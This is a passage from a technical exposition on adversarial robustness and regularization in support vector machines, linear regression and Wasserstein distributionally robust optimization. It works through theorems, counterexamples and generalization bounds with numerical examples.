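Under a Gaussian kernel, two mapped samples are always less than √2 apart. A boundary that separates two samples with opposite labels must therefore be less than 0.71 from at least one of them, so the threshold M is below 0.71 for any data set that contains both classes. With a shared feature-space budget of 0.71 or more, the Gaussian-kernel SVM still solves the robust problem.

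M is often much smaller. For example, M is about 0.01 when 10,000 samples are split evenly between the classes and the kernel is so narrow that the mapped samples are almost at right angles to one another. The exact equivalence fails only for penalties so weak that the SVM fits the training data perfectly.

A second limitation remains. This budget applies to perturbations in the feature space, whereas people usually want protection against changes to the input.

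### The mistaken theorem in the appendix

The appendix of the paper by Xu and colleagues contains a result, Theorem 14, that would have removed this limitation for radial kernels. These are kernels of the form k(x, x′) = f(‖x − x′‖), where f decreases with distance, and the Gaussian kernel is one of them. The theorem asserts that, for every x, w and c > 0,

max of w·Φ(x − δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ c = max of w·(Φ(x) + d) over ‖d‖_H ≤ √(2f(0) − 2f(c))

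The left side is the highest score an adversary can produce by moving the input. The right side is the highest score the adversary can produce by moving the mapped point Φ(x) in any direction within a matching radius. If the two were equal, protecting against changes in the feature space would be the same as protecting against changes to the input, with a known conversion between the budgets.

The theorem is false. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, gave a counterexample with the Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x). The score of an input x′ is then k(x, x′), which has its maximum of 1 at x′ = x, so moving the input away from x cannot raise the score. In the feature space, the adversary can lengthen Φ(x), which raises the score by the full radius. For k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) and c = 1, the radius is about 0.89, so the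 left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is about 1.89.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi traced the error to Equation 19 of the published article. The proof takes a near-optimal perturbed point in the feature space and assumes that some sequence of inputs has images converging to it. This would follow if the images Φ(x) were dense in the feature space, meaning arbitrarily close to every point. But the feature space consists of weighted sums of images and the limits of such sums, and most of these are not close to any single image. Under the Gaussian kernel, all images have length 1, so no sequence of them can converge to a point of length 1.89.

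Theorem 14 is in the appendix, and no other result in the paper uses it, so the main results are unaffected, as Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi say. Half of the theorem is also correct, because moving an input within the radius c never achieves more than moving its image within the matching radius. This agrees with Lemma 7, the one-way bound from the main text, which also covers kernels that aren't radial.

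### How much protection the one-way bound gives

A similar one-way bound holds for regression with squared error. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) allowed each sample to be perturbed by up to δ in feature space. They proved that the worst error over these perturbations is at least as large as the worst error over all inputs whose feature-space images lie within δ of the original input's image. The bound is useful in training because the feature-space maximum has a simple formula, while finding the worst input is generally intractable for a nonlinear function.

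The amount of protection depends on the kernel. A feature-space budget of 0.1 covers input changes of up to about 0.1 under the Gaussian kernel, but only up to about 0.005 under the exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖). Because the exponential kernel has a kink at zero distance, a small input change of length d moves the input's image in feature space by about √(2d), which is much larger than d.

These guarantees may be a poor guide to how robust a kernel classifier is in practice. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor gave no experimental evidence of robustness. Yadav and colleagues attacked the inputs of kernel classifiers directly, using several image and tabular data sets. The kernel classifiers were consistently more robust than neural networks trained without adversarial examples. On some multiclass tasks,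 their accuracy under attack was 40 percentage points higher.

Classifiers with the Laplacian kernel, which has the same kink as the exponential kernel, were among the robust ones, even though the one-way bound guarantees them very little robustness. Robustness also depends on tuning. An earlier study by Wang found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, but Yadav and colleagues found that well-tuned Gaussian SVMs were.

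### When the equivalence is exact in regression

For linear regression, Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out which combinations of loss and uncertainty set give an exact equivalence. Let z = y − Xw be the vector of residuals and let g(z) be the loss. The adversary adds an error matrix Δ to the input table X, which changes the residuals by −Δw. They call robustness and regularization equivalent if the worst-case loss equals g(z) plus a penalty on w for every z and w.

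Their Theorem 1 gives a case where this always holds. The loss g can be any norm or seminorm (a seminorm is like a norm but can be zero for some nonzero vectors), and the penalty h can be any norm. The uncertainty set contains every Δ with g(Δw) ≤ ρh(w) for all w, so the loss measures the size of the adversary's effect. The worst-case loss is then exactly g(z) + ρh(w).

As in the proof for the Lasso, the adversary adds a positive multiple of z to the residuals. For every direction of z, the uncertainty set must contain a matrix that does this, and a set defined through the loss always contains one.

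Other sets may not contain it. For every closed and bounded uncertainty set, some penalty gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bound may not be exact. The table lists the conditions for exactness when the loss is the ℓp norm of z and there are at least two samples. In the table, q* is the exponent of the dual norm, m is the number of samples, and D(p, s) is m^(1/p − 1/s) if p ≤ s and 1 otherwise.

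| Limit on the error matrix Δ | Penalty in the upper bound | Exact if and only if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ‖Δw‖_p ≤ ρh(w) for every w | ρh(w) | always |
| ℓq norm of all entries at most ρ | D(p, q)ρ‖w‖_q* | p is 1, q or ∞ |
| ℓq norm of the singular values at most ρ | D(p, 2)ρ‖w‖_2 | p is 1, 2 or ∞ |
| ‖Δw‖_r ≤ ρ‖w‖_q for every w | D(p, r)ρ‖w‖_q | p is 1, r or ∞ |
| ℓq norm of each sample's row at most ρ | m^(1/p)ρ‖w‖_q* | p is 1 or ∞ |

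The earlier regression results are special cases. El Ghaoui and Lebret's uncertainty set, with errors only in the inputs, is the second row with p = q = 2. The uncertainty set that gives the Lasso, with the same limit on every feature, is the fourth row with q = 1 and p = r = 2.

The equivalence is exact in every row for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ losses because they are easier for an adversary to exploit. The ℓ1 loss adds up the residuals' absolute values, so the adversary only has to push each residual away from zero. The ℓ∞ loss counts only the largest residual, so the adversary can concentrate on that one. For 1 < p < ∞, the change has to point in the same direction as z to have its full effect.

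### A gap that grows with the number of samples

The mismatch can be large. Suppose the loss is the Euclidean length of the residual vector and the adversary may change every entry of X by up to ρ. This is the second row of the table with p = 2 and q = ∞. Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed that the worst-case loss lies between

‖z‖ + ρ‖w‖_1 and ‖z‖ + √m ρ‖w‖_1

With 10,000 samples, the coefficient in the upper bound is 100 times the one in the lower bound.

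The true increase depends on how the residuals are spread across the samples. Suppose there are 100 samples, with w = (3, −4) and ρ = 0.1. The adversary can push every residual 0.7 further from zero. If all the residuals equal 1, their Euclidean length rises from 10 to 17, an increase of 7. If one residual equals 10 and the rest are zero, the length rises from 10 to only about 12.8. The weights and the ordinary loss are the same in both cases, so no penalty that depends on w alone can match the increase in both.

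The upper bound exceeds the true worst case for almost every residual vector, and the exceptions lie on finitely many lines. A user who wants protection against entrywise errors of size ρ therefore can't simply set the penalty coefficient to ρ. The right coefficient depends on residuals that are known only after training.

### Different solutions

When the robust and penalized objectives differ, changing the strength of the penalty may not make their solutions match. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state in Theorem 5 of their preprint that a robust solution may not solve the penalized problem for any positive coefficient, and vice versa. They add that the path of robust solutions for all budgets and the path of penalized solutions for all coefficients need not share any point.

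The example in the preprint does not support the stronger statement that the two solution paths have no point in common. It has one feature, three samples with inputs 2, 1 and 0, and three targets equal to 1. The adversary may move the inputs by a total of ρ. The robust solution is (3 − ρ)/(5 + ρ²) for ρ up to 3 and zero after that, not 3/5 for every ρ as the preprint states. It therefore passes through the same values as the penalized solutions, which cover the range between 0 and 3/5. More generally, when the uncertainty set is a norm ball, both paths reach w = 0 once the adversary's budget or the penalty coefficient is large enough. The published version dropped the statement that the paths have no point in common.

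The weaker statement is correct, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose all three inputs equal 1, the targets are 12, 9 and 9, and the adversary can move the inputs by a total of 0.1. Ordinary least squares gives w = 10, the average target. Any penalty on |w| makes the solution smaller than 10.

The robust solution is w of about 10.25. The first sample has the largest residual, and its target is above the prediction, so the adversary increases the residual by lowering the sample's input from 1 to 0.9. The learner compensates by raising w. No norm penalty can produce this solution, because its weight is larger than the one that best fits the clean data.

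### From regression to classifiers

Theorem 1 of Bertsimas and Copenhaver doesn't apply to the SVM, because the hinge loss is not a seminorm of the margins. In regression, a condition on the loss and the uncertainty set is enough for the equivalence to hold, but for the SVM the data must also satisfy a condition.

The regression problem closest to the SVM uses the ℓ1 loss, which is the sum of absolute residuals. If the adversary has a budget c shared across the samples, the worst-case loss is exactly Σ|z_i| + c‖w‖_* for any data. Unlike the hinge loss, the absolute value has no flat side, so the adversary can use its whole budget on any sample and increase the loss by c‖w‖_*.

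The exact equivalence requires a loss with a constant slope as well as a suitable sample, so it fails for classifiers that use the squared hinge loss, even on non-separable data. If the budget can lower one margin by 0.5, the squared loss increases by 2.25 for a sample with a hinge loss of 2, but by only 1.25 for a sample with a hinge loss of 1. The extra loss therefore depends on the worst sample's position as well as on w.

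A related problem arises in logistic regression. The loss for a sample with margin μ is log(1 + e^(−μ)), whose slope approaches but never reaches 1 in magnitude for badly misclassified samples. Lowering a margin from −1 to −1.5 raises this loss by about 0.39, while the penalty adds 0.5. Under a shared budget, the norm penalty therefore always overestimates the worst-case increase in loss for a logistic classifier with nonzero weights.

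The upper bound still holds for classifiers with any loss that never rises faster than the margin falls, including the logistic loss.

The equivalence also depends on the type of budget. With a separate budget for each sample, the norm moves inside each hinge term, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) notes that ordinary regularization is then only an upper bound on the robust loss, even for non-separable data. If the adversary is given more freedom and may move a small fraction of a sample's weight arbitrarily far away, where the loss is steepest, the norm penalty becomes exact for both the hinge and logistic losses, even on separable data.

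## What changes when the adversary can shift the whole data distribution?

An adversary with a shared budget can move each training sample only as a whole. Distributionally robust optimization gives the adversary more freedom. It treats the training data as a probability distribution with mass 1/m on each of the m samples, and lets the adversary replace this distribution with any other that is close enough. The learner minimizes the largest expected loss over these distributions.

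### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved. Suppose one distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 10, and another has half at 1 and half at 12. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 12 gives a total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Moving the mass at 0 to 12 and the mass at 10 to 1 gives 10.5. No plan gives a total below 1.5, so the distance is 1.5.

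For labeled data, the distance between (x, y) and (x′, y′) is ‖x − x′‖ if the labels agree and ‖x − x′‖ + κ if they differ. If κ is infinite, the adversary cannot change labels.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within a distance ε of the training data. Here ε limits the average movement, so if the adversary moves only whole samples, the movements can total at most mε, which corresponds to a shared budget of c = mε. But the adversary can also split a sample and move, say, only 1% of its mass.

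Other measures of closeness lead to other penalties. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence defines the set of allowed distributions, the adversary can reweight the training samples but cannot create new inputs. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, cite earlier work showing that, for small budgets, such divergences penalize the variance of the loss instead of the norm of the classifier's weights.

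### The penalty for linear classifiers

Suppose a linear classifier has the loss L(y(w·x + b)), and let lip(L) be the Lipschitz constant of L, its steepest slope in absolute value. For the hinge and logistic losses, lip(L) is 1. If L is convex, the inputs can take any value and the labels cannot change, then

max over W(Q, P) ≤ ε of E_Q[L(y(w·x + b))] = (1/m) Σ L(y_i(w·x_i + b)) + ε · lip(L) · ‖w‖_*

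where P is the training distribution, W is the Wasserstein distance and E_Q is the expected value under Q. For the hinge loss, multiplying both sides by m gives the same penalty as the theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor with c = mε, but with no condition on the data.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) derives the norm penalty for the logistic loss as the limiting case in which the adversary cannot change labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) cover convex Lipschitz losses in general.

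The first half of the proof bounds how much the adversary can raise the expected loss. Moving an input by a distance d changes its margin by at most d‖w‖_*, and therefore its loss by at most d · lip(L) · ‖w‖_*. The average distance is at most ε, so the expected loss can rise by at most ε · lip(L) · ‖w‖_*, which is the penalty.

To show that the adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes, take a sample with margin μ and move a fraction p of the total mass from it in the most harmful direction. The budget allows a distance of ε/p. For the hinge and logistic losses, the expected loss rises by

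p[L(μ − ε‖w‖_*/p) − L(μ)]

As p shrinks, the mass moves farther, and almost all of its path lies where the loss is steepest. The increase therefore approaches ε · lip(L) · ‖w‖_*, wherever the sample started.

The two separable samples at +2 and −2 from the earlier counterexample illustrate this. With w = 1 and b = 0, both margins are 2 and the hinge loss is zero. An average budget of 0.25, which corresponds to the shared budget of 0.5 in that example, gives a penalty of 0.25. The table shows what happens when the adversary moves mass from the sample at +2.

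| Share of the total mass moved | Distance | New margin | Hinge loss there | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, the whole sample | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 25 | −23 | 24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 250 | −248 | 249 | 0.249 |

The expected loss approaches 0.25 but never reaches it, so the "max" in the identity is, strictly speaking, a least upper bound. Because the worst-case and penalized objectives now agree for every w and b, they have the same solution, w = 0.5 and b = 0. By contrast, when the adversary could move only whole samples, every w ≥ 2/3 was equally good.

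This exact result relies on a worst case that may contain impossible data. In a spam filter, for example, the probability mass moved a distance of 250 would represent emails with absurd or negative keyword frequencies.

### When moving whole samples is enough

The Wasserstein worst case is always at least as large as the worst case when the adversary can only move whole samples with the same average budget. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that the two are equal if, for every w, at least one training sample lies where the loss has its steepest slope. The adversary can then use its whole budget on that sample and gains nothing by splitting the sample.

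For the hinge loss, this condition means that the data are not separable. For a smoothed hinge loss that is quadratic for margins between 0 and 1 and linear below 0, every w must give at least one sample a negative margin, which again rules out separable data. The logistic loss never reaches its steepest slope, so splitting samples makes a difference for logistic regression on every data set.

The distributional version is also easier to compute. When the condition fails, the Wasserstein problem is still an ordinary penalized one, but according to the 2019 paper, no efficient method was known for the classification problem with whole samples. The Wasserstein identity also holds in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, even though the samples are separable there. However, it protects the inputs themselves only through the one-way bound described earlier.

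### Bounded inputs and uncertain labels

Many inputs have natural limits. For instance, pixel intensities lie in a fixed range, and blood glucose cannot be negative. If the adversary has to respect such limits, it may be unable to move probability mass far enough to raise the expected loss by the full regularization penalty.

Suppose the inputs in the two-sample example must lie between −3 and 3. The adversary does best by moving mass a distance of 5, from +2 to −3, where the hinge loss is 4. With a budget of 0.25, it can move 5% of the mass that far, so the worst-case loss is 0.2 instead of 0.25. The norm penalty is now only an upper bound, and the exact worst case depends on where the samples lie within the limits. For the hinge loss, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an exact convex program that includes the limits. They describe the problem as intractable for logistic regression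 with bounded inputs, although a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can still handle it.

Uncertain labels have the opposite effect and make the worst case larger. For logistic regression, switching the label of a sample with margin μ raises its loss by exactly μ, since log(1 + e^μ) − log(1 + e^(−μ)) = μ. If a switch costs κ, the worst-case expected loss is

min over λ ≥ ‖w‖_* of λε + (1/m) Σ [log(1 + e^(−μ_i)) + max(0, μ_i − λκ)]

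The last term adds a second penalty on samples that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. In the two-sample example with logistic loss, both margins are 2 and the ordinary penalty is 0.25. If κ = 1, the adversary can switch the labels of 25% of the mass and gain 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, twice its gain from moving inputs. If κ is 2 or more, switching labels is no better than moving inputs, and the ordinary penalty is exact again.

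The norm penalty thus corresponds to assuming that the training labels contain no errors. The 2015 paper calls this assumption untenable in most applications and suggests a finite κ. The 2019 paper tested the idea on pairs of similar handwritten digits, training linear SVMs on 500 images and averaging over 100 trials. Of the five values tried, κ = 0.25 gave the best test accuracy at every radius, ahead of the ordinary SVM, which has infinite κ.

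With parameters chosen by cross-validation, the benefit depended on the kernel. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy at telling 3 from 8 rose from 95.2% to 97.0%. With a Gaussian kernel, the gains on the three pairs of digits were 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between trials.

### Squared losses

The squared error has no Lipschitz constant, because it gets steeper without limit. Under the ordinary transport cost, an adversary could make its expected value infinite by moving ever smaller fractions of the mass ever farther. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, solved this by charging for the square of the distance. If the average squared movement is at most ε² and the targets are fixed, the worst-case mean squared error of a linear regression is

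(√MSE + ε‖w‖_*)²

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared error. Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the expression inside the brackets. If the ℓ∞ norm measures the movements, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of w, and the result is the square-root Lasso, the unsquared form of the Lasso discussed earlier.

Here the adversary reaches the worst case by moving each sample in proportion to its residual, without extreme moves. For example, if w = (3, −4), movements are Euclidean, ε = 0.1 and two samples have residuals of 1 and 7, the root mean square residual is 5. Moving the samples by 0.02 and 0.14 uses the whole budget and raises the residuals to 1.1 and 7.7. The root mean square rises to 5.5, which matches the formula.

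With a squared cost, the identity also holds for the squared hinge loss, although it fails for this loss under a shared budget even when the data are non-separable. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) includes this loss among its applications. The worst-case mean is again the square of a sum, but the root mean square of the hinge losses replaces the root mean squared error.

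Chu and colleagues even obtain ridge regression, which adds a squared Euclidean penalty to the ordinary squared error. They write z for the input and target together and set the cost of moving z to z′ at ‖z′ − z‖ · ‖z′ + z‖. The squared error then rises by at most (‖w‖² + 1) times the cost, and the 1 does not affect the solution. This cost is not a distance in the usual sense, because moving z to −z has zero cost. The same small movement also has a higher cost for a point far from zero. The squared penalty therefore has an exact robust interpretation, but its adversary is harder to recognize as a model of noise.

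### Losses that are not convex

Convexity guarantees that a loss is steepest at one end of the line, but Gao and colleagues showed that the guarantee is all the proof needs. They use a duality theorem that turns the adversary's problem into the choice of a price λ for each unit of distance:

worst-case expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + (1/m) Σ max over x of [loss at x − λ‖x − x_i‖]

If λ is at least lip(L) · ‖w‖_*, no move increases the loss by more than λ times the distance moved, so each maximum is just the ordinary loss of the sample. If λ is smaller, the adversary can increase the objective without limit by moving the sample farther. The minimum is therefore at λ = lip(L) · ‖w‖_*, which gives the norm penalty again.

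This argument depends only on the loss's slope far from the data, so the loss can have any shape in between. The paper's stated condition requires the loss to have its steepest slope at both ends of the line. This would exclude the hinge loss, which the paper uses as an example, but the proof needs the loss to rise that steeply at only one end.

Chu and colleagues (2024) relax the assumptions further. The upper bound now requires only that the loss rise from any training sample to any other point by at most a constant times the cost of the move, so the loss doesn't have to be Lipschitz everywhere. Equality under the ordinary cost also requires that from each sample the adversary can reach some point, at a cost of at least ε, where the loss has risen at almost the maximum rate. The cost doesn't have to be a metric.

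The truncated pinball loss, for example, meets the condition. It falls like the hinge loss up to a margin of 1, then rises slowly and levels off, so it isn't convex. A hinge loss capped at 1 can meet the condition only for small budgets and suitably placed samples, because moving a sample can't raise its loss above 1.

### Nonlinear models

Let f be the loss as a function of the input, for a fixed label, and let lip(f) be its Lipschitz constant. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020, Theorem 1) proves that if f is convex, the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε equals the average loss plus ε · lip(f). Linear classifiers with convex losses meet this condition, as do losses that are the maximum of several linear functions of the input. Neural networks and Gaussian-kernel classifiers generally do not,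 so the identity is less general than the title suggests.

For other losses, the theorem gives an upper bound and limits how far it can be from the truth. The limit compares f with its convex envelope f̄, the largest convex function that never exceeds f. The gap is at most

ε · lip(f) − max(0, ε · lip(f̄) − average of f − f̄ over the samples)

If f is convex, then f̄ = f and the gap is zero. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss capped at 1, f̄ is zero everywhere, so the gap could be as large as the entire penalty, and it is when every sample already has a loss of 1.

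A second difficulty with neural networks is that computing lip(f) exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace lip(f) with the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. When labels are fixed, the average loss plus ε · lip(L) times this product is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

A very small network shows how much these two steps can overestimate the increase in loss. Let the score be max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is constant elsewhere. Each of its two layers can stretch a vector by a factor of up to √2, so the product is 2, although the score's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose the only training sample is at x = 5 with label +1, the loss is the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. Multiplying ε by the product gives a penalty of 0.2, and multiplying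 it by the true Lipschitz constant gives 0.1. The adversary's best option is to move 2% of the mass from 5 to 0, which raises the expected loss by 0.02.

The bound may be tighter in practice for kernel classifiers. Cranko and colleagues generated 100 random Gaussian-kernel classifiers centered on images of handwritten digits and compared the penalized loss with the loss under attack, giving the attacker a separate budget for each sample. The two losses were close for every classifier. The attack used a gradient-based search that can miss the worst perturbation, so the true gap may be even smaller. However, the classifiers had random coefficients, and the bound could be looser for trained ones.

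The comparison relies on a chain of inequalities. For the same ε,

per-sample worst case ≤ whole-sample worst case with average budget ε ≤ Wasserstein worst case ≤ average loss + ε · lip(f)

A Lipschitz penalty therefore gives an upper bound on the damage from the attacks used in adversarial training, but the bound may be much larger than the damage itself. In the two-sample example, the first two quantities are 0 and the last two are 0.25. Cranko and colleagues show that the second and third quantities are equal for continuous losses on a compact set if no single point has positive probability. They suggest that finite training sets meet their assumptions, but each of the m training samples has probability 1/m, and the two-sample example shows that equality can fail.

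### Small budgets and gradient penalties

The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the distance that mass moves, then takes the p-th root, so long moves count for more as p grows. At order ∞, no mass may move farther than ε, which is the same as limiting each sample's perturbation to ε.

For smooth losses and small ε, Gao and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus ε times a norm of the input gradients (the derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs), with an error that shrinks faster than ε. The norm depends on the order, as an example with three samples and gradients of length 0, 0 and 3 shows.

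| Order | Limit on the movement | Penalty, to be multiplied by ε | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ | Every movement at most ε | Average gradient length | 1 |
| 2 | Root mean square at most ε | Root mean square gradient length | 1.73 |
| 1 | Average at most ε | Largest gradient length | 3 |

At order 1, the approximation also needs many samples. The adversary can reach steep regions far from the data, so the approximation is accurate only when the largest gradient at the samples is close to the Lipschitz constant. Unlike the identities for linear classifiers, these results apply to nonlinear models, but they hold only in the limit of small budgets. A later version of the paper has "variation regularization" in its title.

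### Choosing the radius

For linear classifiers, the coefficient of the norm penalty equals the radius of the ball when lip(L) is 1, so a rule for choosing the radius also sets the amount of regularization. One rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. When it does, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst-case loss that training minimizes.

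The 2015 paper on logistic regression derives such a radius for distributions in which extreme inputs are very rare. When the number of samples m is large, the radius is of order m^(−1/n), where n is the number of features. With ten features, halving the radius takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many samples. This slow rate is essentially unavoidable for general distributions, because a finite sample approximates a high-dimensional distribution poorly.

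Blanchet and colleagues require only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true weights are the best choice, even if it doesn't contain the true distribution. They choose the smallest radius that meets this condition with a set probability, such as 95%. For a fixed number of features, the resulting penalty coefficient is of order 1/√m, so halving it takes only four times as many samples. The shared budget c = mε, which is the total movement allowed, still grows in proportion to √m.

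For the square-root Lasso with many features, they give an explicit coefficient under standard regularity conditions:

π/(π − 2) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2n)) / √m

Here 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the coefficient is about 0.08 for 10 features and 0.11 for 1,000. In tests on simulated and real data, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation.

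A ball with a radius of order 1/√m is usually too small to contain the true distribution, so the simple guarantee for new data no longer applies. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recovered a guarantee for a radius that shrinks like 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor, by bounding the loss directly instead of requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. Their proof assumes that the allowed weight vectors lie in a bounded set and that their norms stay above some positive minimum. They acknowledge that the second assumption is restrictive for classification.

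## Does robustness explain why regularized classifiers work on new data?

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues describe their proof that SVMs do well on new data as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". In this proof, unlike in the main theorem, training and test samples come independently from the same unknown distribution, and nobody tampers with the data. The only "perturbation" is the chance difference between the training and test samples.

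### Test samples as perturbed training samples

Theorem 8 of the 2009 article concerns linear classifiers whose inputs lie in a bounded region. For any distance ε, every w and b satisfy

probability of error ≤ γ + ε‖w‖ + (1/m) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

where ε is a per-sample radius, the norm is Euclidean and γ is a remainder that goes to zero as the number of training samples m grows. The last two terms are the SVM objective with c = mε, divided by m. Apart from γ, training the SVM therefore minimizes an upper bound on its error rate.

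The proof adds a hypothetical set of m test samples. A test sample can be paired with a training sample if they have the same label and lie within ε of each other, and each sample can belong to only one pair. Moving from the training sample to the test sample lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖, so the test sample's hinge loss is at most ε‖w‖ higher. Every misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss of the paired test samples is an upper bound on how many of them are misclassified. The proof counts every unpaired test sample as an error, and γ is the fraction of test samples that are unpaired. Averaging over all possible test sets then gives a bound on the probability of error.

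For example, suppose ‖w‖ = 2, ε = 0.05, the average training loss is 0.1 and 4% of the test samples have no partner. The error rate is then at most 0.04 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.24.

It remains to show that almost all test samples find partners. Xu and colleagues divide the input region into small cubes with a diagonal of ε and split each cube by label, which gives K cells. Any training sample and test sample in the same cell can form a pair. With enough data, each cell contains nearly equal numbers of both, and the probability that γ reaches a level λ is at most

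2^(K+1) · exp(−mλ²/8)

The convergence can be slow. With two features between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 450 cells, and this formula requires about 250,000 samples to keep γ below 0.1 with 95% probability.

### The proof does not need the equivalence

Each test sample may lie up to ε from the training sample it is paired with, so the budget applies to each sample separately. For this kind of budget, the regularization penalty is only an upper bound on the worst case. That bound is enough for the proof, so Theorem 8 also covers separable data.

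The proof therefore supports a weaker claim than the abstract suggests. It relies on the hinge loss changing by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance, and it holds whether or not an adversary could cause an increase that large.

In their introduction, Xu and colleagues point out that the robust bound does not depend on independent sampling or on how rich the class of candidate classifiers is, which is true when the total distance between the training and test sets is known. In Theorem 8 this distance has to be estimated, which requires independent samples and a count of the cells, so the bound depends on the size of the input space instead of the size of the classifier class.

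### A kernel for which regularization fails

For kernel SVMs, Xu and colleagues pair samples in the input space, because the feature space may have infinitely many dimensions and need infinitely many cells to cover it. This works only if nearby inputs have nearby images in the feature space, which is the smoothness condition of Lemma 7.

They also give a kernel that does not meet this condition. Let k(x, x′) be 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The images of any two different inputs are √2 apart, however similar the inputs are. The trained classifier's score is a weighted sum of the kernel's values at the training samples, plus the offset b. Those values are all zero for any new input, so the classifier gives every new input the same label. If the two classes are equally common, it is wrong half the time, however strong the penalty is, even though a weak penalty lets it fit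 the training data perfectly.

The norm penalty still protects this classifier against small perturbations in the feature space, but this doesn't help on new data because no new input maps close to a training sample. Regularization therefore cannot fully explain good performance on new data. The kernel must also map inputs that tend to share a label to nearby points in the feature space.

### The consistency proof

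A learning method is consistent if its error rate approaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, as the number of samples grows. Steinwart had already proved that SVMs are consistent. Xu and colleagues prove it again in Theorem 13, for kernels that satisfy the smoothness condition and can approximate every continuous function, as the Gaussian kernel can.

Steinwart's proof has four steps, and Xu and colleagues replace the last one, which shows that the SVM's loss on new data approaches its training loss. Steinwart used complexity and stability arguments for this step, while Xu and colleagues use the pairing argument with a penalty coefficient ε that shrinks as data accumulate. The classifier with w = 0 and b = 0 has an objective of 1, so the trained classifier has ‖w‖ ≤ 1/ε. An unpaired test sample can then have a hinge loss of order 1/ε, so the argument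 works if ε shrinks slowly enough for γ/ε to go to zero.

"Slowly enough" is a strong condition. In a footnote's example, ε is at least m^(−1/8) and the number of cells is at most m^(1/8)/ln 2 − 1. With 100 million samples, ε would then be at least 0.1 and there would be at most 13 cells. The theorem is about the limit of infinite data and gives little information about any realistic training set.

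The proof shows that consistency can be derived from robustness, but it cannot establish that robustness is *the* reason for consistency, because an earlier proof reached the same result by a different argument.

### Algorithmic robustness

The pairing argument works for many methods besides the SVM. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) based a general definition on it. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the space of labeled samples can be divided into K cells so that the trained model's loss on any training sample differs by at most ε from its loss on any other possible sample in the same cell. ε is a difference in loss, not a distance between samples. Its value may depend on the training data, but the cells must be chosen independently of that data.

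If the loss is always between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the expected loss on new data and the training loss is at most

ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

where n is the number of training samples and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The two terms account for the two ways training loss can differ from the expected loss on new data. The first term, ε, is the most that the loss on a new sample can differ from the loss on a training sample in the same cell. The second term limits the effect of having too many training samples from some cells and too few from others, using the same inequality for random counts as the earlier proof.

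The cells have to be fixed before the training data is seen, because otherwise pure memorization would count as robust. For example, a model could be right on its training samples and wrong on every other input. If the cells could depend on the data, one cell could hold all the training samples and a second could hold everything else. K would then be 2, and ε would be 0 because no training sample would share a cell with a sample the model gets wrong. The bound would imply almost no gap for a model that fails on all new data. Xu and Mannor left open whether some useful bound holds when the cells depend on the data, as they would for nearest-neighbor methods.

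Several familiar methods fit the definition:

- **Large-margin classifiers.** If every training sample is more than a distance r from the decision boundary, cells of diameter r that contain only one label give ε = 0 for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
- **SVMs.** If training minimizes λ‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, comparison with w = 0 shows that ‖w‖ is at most 1/√λ. For a linear SVM and cells of diameter r, ε is therefore at most r/√λ. With λ = 0.01 and r = 0.01, this is 0.1.
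- **Neural networks.** Suppose the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most α, the activation function has a slope of at most β and the network has L layers. For absolute prediction error, ε is (1 + (αβ)^L)r, where r limits the variation of each coordinate within a cell. (The main text leaves out the 1, but the lemma in the appendix includes it.)

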